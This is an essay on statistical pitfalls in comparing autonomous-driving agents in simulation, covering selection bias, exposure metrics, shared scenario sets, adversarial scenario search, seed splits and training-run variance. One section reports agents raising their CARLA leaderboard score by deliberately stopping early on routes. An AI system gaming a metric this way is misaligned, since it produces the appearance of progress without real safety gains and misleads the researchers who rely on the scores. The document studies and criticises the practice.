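Such an analysis can also show a gain when the feature has no effect on collisions. Suppose an inattentive driver follows the agent in half of all runs, and the simulator doesn't record which half. The baseline agent and the agent with the feature both collide in 10% of those runs and 2% of the others, so each has an overall rate of 6%. To concentrate on dangerous moments, the researcher keeps only the runs in which the following driver braked hard. Behind the baseline agent, only the inattentive drivers brake hard, so the collision rate in its remaining runs is 10%. The agent with the feature slows down so often that every following driver brakes hard at some point, so all its runs are kept and its rate stays at 6%.

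| | All runs | Only runs with hard braking behind |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6% | 10% |
| Agent with feature | 6% | 6% |

The selection keeps only the baseline's worst runs but all of the other agent's runs, so the useless feature seems to prevent 40% of collisions. Matching runs by how hard the following driver braked would bias the comparison in a similar way.

Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, notes that no single approach is right for every observational study, because estimates can be biased whether or not they adjust for a post-treatment variable. A researcher with a simulator has an easier job, because the starting traffic, weather and seeds are set before the agent acts. The researcher can make these equal and leave everything that follows alone.

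Log replay also keeps queues from affecting the comparison. It avoids the selection problem in the table above because it discards no runs and gives both agents exactly the same cars. But those cars can't react to the agent by forming a queue, so a feature that works by preventing queues will show no benefit.

Some effects of an agent's driving occur in a simulator but would not occur on a road, such as rear-end collisions under replay and the worsening of *AETHER*'s images as the agent moves away from the recorded path. *AETHER* therefore marks each step as trusted or not, and the trusted share ranged from 61% for GaussianFusion to 87% for UniAD. In reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened in trusted steps. *AETHER* reports the remaining collisions separately, which seems right, because deleting them before comparing the agents would again select data based on how each agent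 drove.

### Scoring better by driving less

An agent's driving also affects which hazards it encounters. Hazards are spread along a route, so an agent that stops early never reaches the later ones, and one that drives very slowly may run out of time before reaching them.

CARLA's old rule, which multiplied the score by a factor for every infraction, could reward stopping early. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set the factors between 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping pays. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the share that the agent completes, and I the average factor by which infractions multiply its score per kilometre. The expected score is then roughly

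score = 100 × x × I^(xL)

Driving further raises x but shrinks the last term exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

x = −1 / (L × ln I)

If x is above 1, the agent should finish the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that their own agent had I = 0.43 on routes averaging 10.3 km, which gives x = 0.115, or about 1.2 km. To be safe, they made it stop after 1.5 km. Its completion rate fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, and its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. A researcher who labeled the second version "with feature" could have reported a fivefold improvement even though the agent had learned nothing new. None of the good entries on the leaderboard at the time completed more than about 18% of the route, so they were probably also stopping early, whether on purpose or not.

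CARLA said that such strategies went against the spirit of the leaderboard, because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their agents. If an agent collects k penalty points per kilometre, its score under the current rule is

score = 100 × x / (1 + kLx)

which always rises with x. The table shows both rules for an agent that hits one car per kilometre on a 10 km route.

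| Distance driven | Cars hit | Score, old rule | Score, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

The new rule removes the incentive to stop, but the driving score still doesn't measure safety. Between 5 km and 10 km, the agent's score rises even though the agent hits five more cars. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different formula, 100 × x × I, which uses the frequency of infractions and also always rewards finishing.

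CARLA penalizes slow driving separately, adding up to 0.4 penalty points after each quarter of the route. An agent that gets the maximum penalty every time but hits nothing scores 100 / 2.6, or 38, while one that keeps up with traffic and hits a pedestrian scores 50. A feature that works by slowing the car down could easily reduce collisions and still lower the driving score.

### Collisions per run, per kilometre or per completed route

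The result of dividing collisions by exposure depends on how exposure is measured. In an invented example, each agent gets 100 runs on 10 km routes, and the agent with the feature often freezes at junctions.

| | Baseline | Agent with feature | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed | 90 | 40 | |
| Distance driven | 950 km | 500 km | |
| All collisions | 38 | 20 | |
| Collisions on completed routes | 27 | 4 | |
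| Collisions per run | 0.38 | 0.20 | −47% |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0% |
| All collisions per completed route | 0.42 | 0.50 | +18% |
| Collisions per route, completed routes only | 0.30 | 0.10 | −67% |

Collisions per run doesn't account for distance, and the agent with the feature drove about half as far. An agent that never moved might score zero. This is plausible because Tetteh and Fleming's experiment also produced agents that made little progress.

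Collisions per kilometre corrects for distance but not for how dangerous each kilometre is. If the agent freezes just before each difficult junction, it drives mostly on the easy stretches, and its rate looks better than it would on the whole route. The measure can also make a slow agent look worse than it should, because other cars have more time to hit it on each kilometre. CARLA's leaderboard reports infractions per kilometre, so those figures are only meaningful alongside the completion rate.

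Dividing all collisions by the number of completed routes penalizes freezing, but it combines collisions and failures to finish in one number. The 18% increase in the table comes entirely from unfinished routes, so a reader who saw only that figure would wrongly think the agent had become more dangerous to drive near.

Counting only the collisions on completed routes is the worst choice, although it can seem the fairest. It compares the 40 routes that the agent with the feature finished, which were probably the easy ones, with the 90 that the baseline finished. Coppock (2019) describes the same mistake in an experiment where researchers emailed election officials under different names. The officials answered 70.5% of emails from non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But the name can affect whether an official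 replies, so the two sets of replies may come from different kinds of officials.

A safer approach is to keep every assigned run in the denominator and sort the runs into those that finished without a collision, those that had a collision, and those that did neither. Distelzweig and colleagues partly do this by giving a run a score of zero if the agent causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. That prevents a stationary agent from scoring well, but the score alone doesn't show whether an agent crashed or just stopped, so the three counts should be reported with it.

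## How should a shared set of scenarios be built?

Counting every assigned run makes a comparison fair only if both agents were assigned the same scenarios. The simplest way to ensure this is to fix a list of scenarios in advance and run both agents on all of it. In the earlier notation, P1 and P0 are then the same distribution, so E_P1[Y0] − E_P0[Y0] is zero and no reweighting is needed to correct for scenario mix.

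A shared set of scenarios should include avoidable hazards. On empty roads neither agent crashes, and when a collision is unavoidable both do, so neither kind of scenario can show whether the feature helps. The set also shouldn't favour one agent, and neither agent should have encountered the scenarios during training or tuning.

### One event per route

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *Bench2Drive* from 220 short routes in reaction to the official CARLA routes, which were then 7 to 10 km long and full of hazards. Every entrant scored less than 10 out of 100 on those. The short routes cover 44 kinds of event, such as a cut-in or an accident blocking the lane, with five routes for each in different towns and weather.

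The main reason given for using short routes was the variance of the driving score. Under the multiplicative rule, three drives that each complete 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights score 90, 63 and 44.1. On ten short routes with one traffic light each, running one more red light lowers the average score by only 3 points.

Real gains shrink along with the spread, so a smaller spread isn't automatically an advantage. Suppose the baseline fails at 20% of events and the agent with the feature fails at 10%. Suppose also that each failure multiplies the score by 0.7, failures are independent, and both agents finish every route.

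| Events | Format | Expected gain | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One long route | 19.9 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 short routes | 3.0 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| 90 | One long route | 6.1 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 90 short routes | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

With ten events, one long route and a set of short routes are equally informative. With 90, roughly the number on CARLA's public leaderboard routes, the long route pushes both scores towards zero, and the short routes are about twice as informative. Short routes also stop one mishap from affecting later events and show which kind of event caused a failure.

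The results for individual skills come from few runs, though. Bench2Drive sorts its events into five skills, and "give way" covers only two kinds of event, with ten routes between them. So a single route changes that score by 10 points, and many Bench2Drive routes give inconsistent outcomes when the same agent repeats them.

Jia and colleagues also published 10,000 training clips, so that researchers can train competing agents on the same data. But the clips show the same 44 kinds of event as the test, so an agent might do well by memorising what these events look like in CARLA.

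### Changing one factor at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this kind of memorisation with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains an ordinary CARLA scenario. The other keeps the same location, road layout, starting positions and traffic settings but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian crossing the road with an animal.

On the changed routes, the success rates of seven trained agents fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their original values. A rule-based expert, which Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended to handle the new scenarios, lost only 1.8%, so the routes could still be completed.

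The changes also altered the ranking. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, succeeded on 85.0% of the ordinary routes, compared with 78.5% for TransFuser++. On the changed routes, PlanT 2.0 succeeded on 58.0% and TransFuser++ on 61.1%. In one roadworks scenario, removing the traffic cones but leaving the large warning sign cut PlanT 2.0's combined score from 100 to 0. The lane was still blocked, so PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to react to the cones.

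To test a safety feature this way, a researcher would run both agents on both routes of every pair. Suppose the feature raises the success rate from 70% to 80% on the ordinary routes but only from 50% to 51% on the changed ones. Reporting only the average gain of 5.5 points would hide the fact that the feature hardly helps with unfamiliar hazards.

Some Fail2Drive routes test for needless caution, with roadworks in the next lane or a crowd standing safely on the pavement. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way. Any set of scenarios for testing a safety feature should include routes like these, because a set with a real hazard on every route favours an agent that brakes for everything.

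### Varying a gap in measured steps

A pair of routes shows whether a change matters, but not at what point the agent's behaviour changes. To find that point, Bulat and colleagues use "scenario families", in which one measured quantity varies in small steps. In one family, the agent has to drive between two parked cars, and the gap between them is set to 12 widths, from 3.64 metres down to zero. The agent's car is 1.84 metres wide, and a gap below 2.30 metres counts as blocked, to allow for the mirrors and some clearance. Eight of the widths are passable and four are blocked, and each agent drives every width with three traffic seeds.

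At each width, Bulat and colleagues record how often the agent attempts the gap and how often it gets through without contact. They find the width at which each rate crosses 50%. For TFv6, a later agent in the TransFuser family, those widths are 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it mostly attempts gaps it can get through. BridgeDrive, another trained agent, attempts every gap, including the closed one, but usually gets through without contact only when the gap is at least 2.90 metres wide.

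| Agent | Driving score, all widths | Passable widths | Blocked widths | Stops at blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 67.8 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 64.3 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 62.7 | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 of 12 |

The overall scores differ by only about 5 points and don't show that one agent always stops at a blocked gap while the other two never do. SimLingo scores highest because the driving score counts the distance it covers after pushing past the parked cars.

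An agent that stops for parked cars may not wait for moving ones. In two other scenario families, the agent has to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the time between the oncoming cars varies. A gap counts as too short if it is under about 1.5 seconds, which is the one second a car already rolling needs to cross plus half a second of margin. Bulat and colleagues measure the gaps from recordings of the runs, because congestion can stretch them beyond their planned length. TFv6 waited at only 6 of the 29 gaps that were too short, and most of the other trained agents never waited.

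Their warehouse robot provides the most useful result for someone testing a trained feature. They retrained its whole network on demonstrations from two families of gaps and tested it on a third, in which stacks of cartons narrow an aisle.

| | Clean passes through passable gaps | Stops at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 11 of 35 | 15 of 15 |
| After retraining | 35 of 35 | 0 of 15 |

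The retrained robot hit something at every blocked gap. If the list of scenarios had included only passable gaps, the retraining would have looked like a complete success.

Bulat and colleagues also use a summary called decision accuracy, which is the average of the two rates:

before = ½ × (11/35 + 15/15) = 0.66

after = ½ × (35/35 + 0/15) = 0.50

This shows the loss on the carton stacks. But average decision accuracy over all three families rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so the two rates need to be reported separately.

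### Finding and removing broken scenarios

A scenario can pass geometric checks and still fail once the simulation starts. For one family of scenarios, Bulat and colleagues considered 23 roadside objects. Two failed the geometric checks. Another seven passed but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road when the simulator applied physics. The remaining 14 went into the test.

Two more faults showed up only in the recorded runs. A vending machine fell over as soon as the simulator placed it. In the densest stream of oncoming traffic, cars that started 0.45 seconds apart hit each other before the agent arrived. Bulat and colleagues excluded both variants from every score, and they describe a register that records the evidence for excluding the traffic variant.

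These exclusions don't bias the comparison, because both faults occurred in every run before the agent could have caused them. Dropping a scenario because one agent got strange results in it could introduce bias, since that selects runs by how the agent drove.

A scenario may be solvable even if an expert driver fails it. Fail2Drive uses its rule-based expert to check that new scenarios are solvable. In one family of scenarios from Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine sticks out into the lane but always leaves at least 2.32 metres clear. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, while the trained agent HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 of 36, so the expert check would have wrongly rejected the whole family. Measuring the free space is more reliable, although someone still has to decide how much clearance is enough.

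### The same encounters with and without the system

Aviation has used shared scenarios for decades to judge systems that warn pilots of an impending collision. Engineers simulate a large set of encounters between two aircraft, once with the system and once without. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, define the risk ratio as

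risk ratio = Σ wᵢ × P(near collision in encounter i, with the system) / Σ wᵢ × P(near collision in encounter i, without it)

where wᵢ is the weight that a statistical model of air traffic gives to encounter i. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A risk ratio of 1 means that the system has no effect, and lower is better. The International Civil Aviation Organization's targets are 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 if it does.

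Katz and colleagues compared three systems, which tell the pilot to climb or descend, to turn, or to change speed. When the pilot's own aircraft was hovering, the risk ratios were 0.028 for climbing or descending, 0.172 for turning and 0.209 for changing speed, so changing speed looked only slightly worse than turning. In encounters between cruising aircraft, drawn from a model built on nine months of radar data, the risk ratio for changing speed was 6 to 69 times as high as those for the other two systems. One reason is that slowing down only delays a head-on collision. Each comparison was fair, but a researcher who used only the hovering encounters would have badly underestimated how much worse changing speed is for cruising aircraft.

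Established systems indicate how large the effects can be. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, cites simulations in which the standard system, TCAS, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it and 62-fold if both do and the pilots respond. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that TCAS's successor, ACAS X, lowers the probability of a near collision by a further 17% to 54% in large sets of simulated encounters.

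Flying the same encounters with and without a collision avoidance system also reveals harm the system causes. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) separates "unresolved" near collisions, which happen both with and without the avoidance manoeuvre, from "induced" ones, which happen only with it. Suppose 100 near collisions occur without the system and 18 with it, all with equal weights. If 15 of the 18 also occurred without it, the risk ratio of 0.18 splits into 0.15 unresolved and 0.03 induced. A driving researcher could separate collisions in the same way, but if the simulator doesn't repeat runs exactly, some will look induced only by chance.

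Driving benchmarks usually lack weights for how often each scenario occurs on real roads. Bench2Drive, for example, has five routes for every kind of event, however common that event is, so its average doesn't estimate the crash rate in any real place.

### Scenarios aimed at one agent

Random scenarios rarely produce a crash, so researchers often search for ones that do. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from a recorded traffic scene and changes the path of one nearby vehicle. It runs the driving system on the altered scene, scores how badly the system's plan turns out, and uses the score to choose the next change. The resulting scenario is tailored to that system's weaknesses.

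They then tested each of four systems on the scenarios found against the others. The table shows the collision rates for two of the systems, NMP and PLT. The test was open-loop, with each system producing a single five-second plan.

| Scenarios | NMP | PLT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 12.1% |
| Found against NMP | 42.2% | 14.5% |
| Found against PLT | 21.5% | 31.6% |
| Found against a third system, P3 | 24.2% | 22.2% |
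| Found against a fourth system, IL | 17.1% | 9.5% |

PLT looks much safer than NMP on scenarios found by searching for NMP's failures, while NMP looks safer on those found by searching for PLT's. If a researcher searches for scenarios where the baseline fails and then tests both agents on them, even a useless feature may seem to help, because retraining can change which scenarios an agent fails.

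Cross-testing avoids this. The researcher searches equally hard for failures of each agent, runs both agents on both sets, and reports the sets separately. Doing better on both sets is strong evidence in an agent's favor. Neither agent does so here, but PLT has the lower average over the two sets (about 23%, compared with 32%). PLT also does better on the scenarios found against P3 and IL, which are a more neutral test because the search wasn't aimed at either of the two agents being compared.

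The problem persists with newer agents. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, generated 50 dangerous scenes against each of two agents and used them for extra training. DiffusionDrive, one of the agents, lowered its collision rate on a separate benchmark by 18.3 points after training on the scenes generated against it, but by only 6.7 points after training on those generated against the other agent. Before training, Seyam and colleagues discarded the 15% of generated attacks that left no safe way out, which is a sensible rule for test scenarios too.

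Some searches may produce scenarios that are less specific to the driving system used in the search. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trained a program to create dangerous traffic, then swapped the driving system under test without retraining the program. The program still scored 86% to 88% on its main measure of success. But scenarios can be dangerous for two driving systems without being equally hard for both, so cross-testing is still worthwhile.

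### Separate seeds for training, tuning and testing

A fixed list also becomes less useful as researchers tune their agents to it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a useless feature on the same test, and each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will appear to gain 3.7 points on average. Choosing a version on one set of seeds and testing only that version on another set removes this bias.

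*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) follows a clear version of this protocol. It studies teams of cooperating programs, such as simulated firefighters. Each seed determines an episode's world, and the seeds are divided into three pools.

| Purpose | Seeds | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 301 onward | About 12,000 worlds, the same for every method |
| Validation | 100 onward | Choosing settings and monitoring progress, with 30 or 50 worlds for monitoring |
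| Test | 201 to 300 | The 100 worlds behind the reported results |

Every method gets the same tuning procedure and budget, and the tuning never uses the test worlds. Saleh Abadi and colleagues test only the final version of each program, so they can't pick an earlier one that happened to score well. They compare the methods world by world on the 100 test seeds. However, they trained each method only once, and testing in new worlds can't show how much the results would vary with another training run.

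Separate seeds only help if they produce different tests. On a Bench2Drive route, a new seed only changes the traffic slightly, so a researcher should also hold back some routes or whole kinds of event from training. Fail2Drive, for example, bans training on its routes, scenario definitions and new objects, although it allows pretraining on large outside datasets. The evaluation procedure also has to use the seeds as given, which didn't happen in Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive test.

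### Relevance to real roads

A shared set makes the comparison fair for the scenarios in it, but the result may not hold on real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that theirs does, and argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. "Necessary" seems too strong to me as a general rule, since an agent might fail because of CARLA's artificial images and still cope with real ones.

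Aviation has an advantage because its encounter models are based on radar data. Even so, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes flight tests as essential, since a simulation may miss some of the complexity of real operations.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies that develop self-driving cars, found that practitioners take a similar view. They describe simulation, proving grounds and public roads as providing different kinds of evidence that can't replace one another. Proving grounds add real sensors and vehicles under controlled conditions, and public roads add situations that simulation may not represent well enough.

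## Does the comparison test the feature or one training run?

A researcher who trains each agent only once is comparing two particular agents, even if the set of scenarios is well built and the seeds are matched. If the agent with the safety feature crashes less, the result supports the claim that it is safer than the other agent, but not yet the broader claim that training with the feature makes agents safer.

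Training is partly random, so a difference between two trained agents may not come from the feature being tested. A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its training examples in a random order, and a reinforcement learning agent also tries random actions. Repeating the same training with a new random seed produces a different agent, which may crash more or less often. A company choosing between two finished agents only needs to know which one crashes less. A paper that recommends a collision penalty needs evidence that the penalty reduces crashes across training runs, because its readers will train their own agents.

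Saleh Abadi and colleagues used a single training seed, 42, for every version of their method. On one map, removing a component raised the score from 6.91 to 8.78, a statistically significant difference. That is good evidence about those two trained programs, but the component may still be useful in general, because seed 42 may have happened to suit the simpler version. The researchers therefore report their comparisons as conditional on that shared seed.

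### Extra tests can't replace extra training runs

An agent's score in one test has three parts:

score = average for the training recipe + luck in training + luck in the test

Let s_T be the standard deviation of the luck in training and s_E that of the luck in the test. If the researcher trains k agents of each kind and tests each of them m times, then

variance of the difference ≈ 2 × (s_T² / k + s_E² / (km))

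Extra tests shrink only the second term, and matched test seeds affect only that term. The table shows the standard error of the difference when s_T is 10 percentage points and s_E is 5.

| Training runs of each kind | Tests of each trained agent | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 |

With one training run of each kind, the standard error never falls below 14 points. Ten training runs, each tested once, use the same number of tests as the second row but cut the standard error to about a third.

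A researcher with one training run of each kind can't see this problem in the data. Results from ten tests of each agent vary only by chance in the tests, which suggests a standard error of 2.2 points, so any difference above 4.4 looks significant. If the feature were useless, about 76% of such experiments would still produce a "significant" difference, half of them in the feature's favour. The two agents would differ, but because of chance variation between training runs rather than the feature.

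Training usually costs far more than testing, so some repeated testing is still worthwhile. For a fixed budget, the best number of tests per trained agent is

m = (s_E / s_T) × √(cost of a training run / cost of a test)

If a training run uses as much of the budget as 100 tests, the example gives m = 5. The rest of the budget should go to more training runs.

### How large is training variation?

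Driving scores can vary a little or a lot between training runs of the same model. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* reports the average of three training runs, each tested three times, for every experiment on its design choices. For seven versions of TransFuser, the standard deviation between training runs was between 1 and 9 driving-score points, and typically about 6. With three training runs of each kind, a typical comparison therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The score was 39 before one change to how the network summarises its view of the scene and 43 after it, a difference well within that margin.

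Each standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from three runs. An observed value of 1 is compatible with a true value of 6.

The same research group's *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* says that chance heavily influenced results on the LAV benchmark, a set of CARLA routes, unless the group averaged three training runs, each tested three times. The paper objects that single-seed evaluations have become common again and urges reviewers to ask for at least three seeds. That is a sensible minimum, but if training varies this much, three runs can establish only a large gain.

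At the other extreme, *CLOVER* (2026) reports that three training runs differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM. That test is open-loop and adds no noise, so training variation may not be as small in a closed loop.

Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) made this problem widely known in reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although both came from the same algorithm. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split doesn't show how often such a large difference would occur. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers averaged only their best runs.

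*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) reports 100 training runs on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On one task, a common algorithm failed in 30% of runs and learned the task in the rest. If a researcher trained one agent with a useless feature and one without it, and each had a 30% chance of failing in this way, then in 21% of experiments only the agent without the feature would fail, and the feature would seem to have prevented a failure.

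An average can hide such failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues proposed better ways to summarise a few training runs. A popular one is a confidence interval for the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The interquartile mean is more stable than an ordinary mean, but it is a poor choice as the only summary of a safety feature, because the worst quarter may contain the dangerous agents. Their performance profiles include those agents because they plot the whole distribution of results.

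Tanaka and Mahmood also point out that a confidence interval narrows as training runs are added, even if the results stay just as spread out. With only a few runs, the simplest remedy is to publish each result.

The training runs also need different seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains agents in a robot simulator, five runs with the same seed produced identical agents, while five runs with different seeds varied by about 7%. Repeating the same seed is a good check that the software is reproducible, but it doesn't measure training variation.

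### What must be equal in training?

More training runs can't isolate the feature's effect if the two training recipes differ in anything else. Both kinds of agent need the same training data and traffic, the same amount of training, equal tuning effort, the same rule for choosing the final version, and the same components apart from the feature.

Differences in training data can outweigh a feature's effect. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists published Bench2Drive scores of 88.0 for BridgeDrive trained on one expert driver's examples and 96.3 for a version trained on another's. The two versions may differ in other ways too, but a researcher who added a safety feature while switching to the second expert's examples could mistakenly credit the feature with most of the 8-point difference.

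In reinforcement learning, the agent's own driving produces its training data. A researcher can give both agents the same towns, traffic settings and starting situations, but their experiences will differ once they drive differently. Any difference in experience that the feature causes is part of its effect, as with differences in traffic during a test.

The agents being compared should train for the same number of simulation steps, not episodes. An agent that crashes less often drives longer in each episode, so it would get more practice from the same number of episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against steps for a similar reason.

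Unequal tuning is harder to notice. Suppose a useless feature has an adjustable weight. The researcher trains one agent with each of five weights and keeps the best, but trains only one baseline. If s_T is 10 points, the chosen agent will beat the baseline by about 11.6 points on average. Testing both on fresh scenarios won't remove this gain, because a lucky training run made the chosen agent better, even though the feature did nothing.

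To remove the bias, the researcher has to train new agents with the chosen weight and new training seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calls this two-stage approach reasonable, but warns that it doesn't account for uncertainty about which setting is best. Repeating the whole procedure, including the search for a weight, captures that uncertainty but takes much more computation. The baseline's settings need the same search, or the agent with the feature may perform better because the researcher spent more time tuning it.

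Similar selection can occur within a single training run. Researchers save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, as it trains. If they keep the checkpoint with the best test score for one agent and the last checkpoint for the other, the first agent has an unfair advantage. They can avoid this by using the last checkpoint for both agents, or by using a separate validation set to choose each agent's checkpoint from the same number of candidates.

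It has long been hard to tell why driving agents improved. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger argued in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that new methods also changed minor parts of the system, which left the source of their gains unclear. For example, a module that refined LAV's planned path raised its route completion by 50 points, but it was also the only part of LAV to receive the target points, which mark the centre of the lane about every 30 metres.

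One version of TransFuser was trained with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right", to test how much target points matter. The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average, compared with 56% for the other. This difference is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it probably isn't luck. Target points may therefore explain much of what LAV's refinement module seemed to achieve.

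The problem persists in newer agents built on large vision-language models. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, note that a final score mixes the effects of architecture, training data and later fine-tuning. They also found that some papers let the agent propose several paths, then report the score of the best one, chosen using the correct answer, which a car on the road doesn't have. Choosing the best of six paths this way added 0.90 to 1.34 points on NAVSIM, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier methods.

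Fu and colleagues then trained 36 models, changing one factor at a time. None of the changes significantly improved on their starting recipe. Replacing the part of the network that produces the planned path lowered the score by 5.9 points with one alternative and 13.5 with another. An author who replaced that part while adding a safety feature could therefore hide a real gain from the feature or report a false one.

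Their 95% intervals come from resampling the 136 driving logs in the test, after averaging over any repeated training runs, so they cover variation between driving scenes but not between training runs. A narrow interval therefore supports the claim about the trained models better than the claim about the training recipe.

### A gain in three training runs out of three

The closed-loop experiment in *MOVER* is a good example of careful current practice. MOVER is an addition to BridgeDrive meant to make better use of things that aren't moving, such as a waiting pedestrian. Li and colleagues compared it with one control that had the same extra training without the addition, and another that had the addition but gave every part of the scene equal weight. They trained each version with three seeds and paired the simulator conditions when testing on all 220 Bench2Drive routes.

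| Training seed | Extra training only | Equal weights | MOVER | MOVER minus equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.95 | 96.25 | 96.61 | +0.36 |
| 1 | 95.12 | 95.48 | 95.83 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 95.68 | 96.02 | 97.12 | +1.10 |
| Average | 95.58 | 95.92 | 96.52 | +0.60 |

MOVER had the highest score with every seed. But if the researchers had trained each version only once, using different seeds, they could have compared MOVER's seed 1 with the equal-weights control's seed 0 and concluded that MOVER lowers the score by 0.42 points.

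The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.43. With three pairs, the estimate of that spread has only two degrees of freedom, meaning two independent pieces of information. The 95% interval then needs a multiplier of 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96:

0.60 ± 4.30 × 0.43 / √3 = −0.47 to 1.67

The interval includes zero, and Li and colleagues say the gain isn't statistically significant. If the mean and spread stayed the same, five pairs would be enough for the interval to exclude zero.

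Counting wins doesn't solve the problem either. If each version were equally likely to win any pair, one version or the other would win all three pairs in a quarter of experiments. At least six pairs are needed to bring the probability of such a sweep below 5%. *NativeDrive* (2026) likewise reports a gain at each of three training seeds, averaging 0.41 points on NAVSIM, and describes the benefit as consistent. Three gains are encouraging, but even if a feature had no effect, the version with it would win all three comparisons one time in eight.

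The controls in *MOVER* also show how much of the apparent gain has other sources. The unmodified BridgeDrive scored 95.35, which is 1.17 points below MOVER's average. Extra training accounts for 0.23 of that gap and the equally weighted addition for 0.34, which leaves 0.60 for MOVER's way of choosing weights. These figures are rough because the 95.35 comes from a single run. BridgeDrive's published average is 96.34, only 0.18 points below MOVER's.

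All nine agents in the table seem to start from the same trained version of BridgeDrive. If so, the spread between seeds reflects only variation in the extra training, and a BridgeDrive retrained from scratch might benefit more or less. Li and colleagues counted infractions only for MOVER's seed 0, so they can't compare collisions, and they rightly don't claim a closed-loop safety gain.

### Do shared training seeds help?

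In *MOVER*, seed 1 had the lowest score in all three versions, so the pairing removed some of the variation. The training seed may have caused the low scores, or the paired simulator conditions may have, if the traffic tested with seed 1 was harder.

If results from agents trained on the same seed have a correlation of r, the first term of the variance formula shrinks from s_T² / k to s_T² (1 − r) / k. With r = 0.75 and s_T = 10, the lowest possible standard error for a single pair falls from 14 points to 7. However, one pair isn't enough to estimate r, so a comparison with shared seeds still needs several training runs. Sharma found high correlations in an economic simulator, but there are good reasons to expect lower ones when training a driving agent.

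In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that began as exact copies and saw the same examples in the same order, then slightly altered one copy at a chosen point in training. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two networks diverge to different solutions. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on, and networks already trained on other data were usually far more stable.

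A collision penalty can change the network's updates from the first crash onward, and the agent then drives differently and gathers different experience. If one generator supplies the random numbers for both the agent's actions and the traffic, runs with and without the penalty soon use those numbers differently too. Two agents trained from scratch, one with the penalty and one without, may therefore have little in common even if they share a seed. Sharing seeds is more likely to help when a researcher adds the feature late, to an agent that already drives well.

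*The Butterfly Effect* tested image and language networks, and it measured whether the networks differed, not whether one performed worse. Two driving agents could reach different solutions and still crash equally often. Each project therefore needs to measure how strongly shared training seeds correlate its agents' collision rates. Sharing seeds takes little effort and doesn't bias the average difference, so it is worth doing as long as nobody assumes the benefit in advance.

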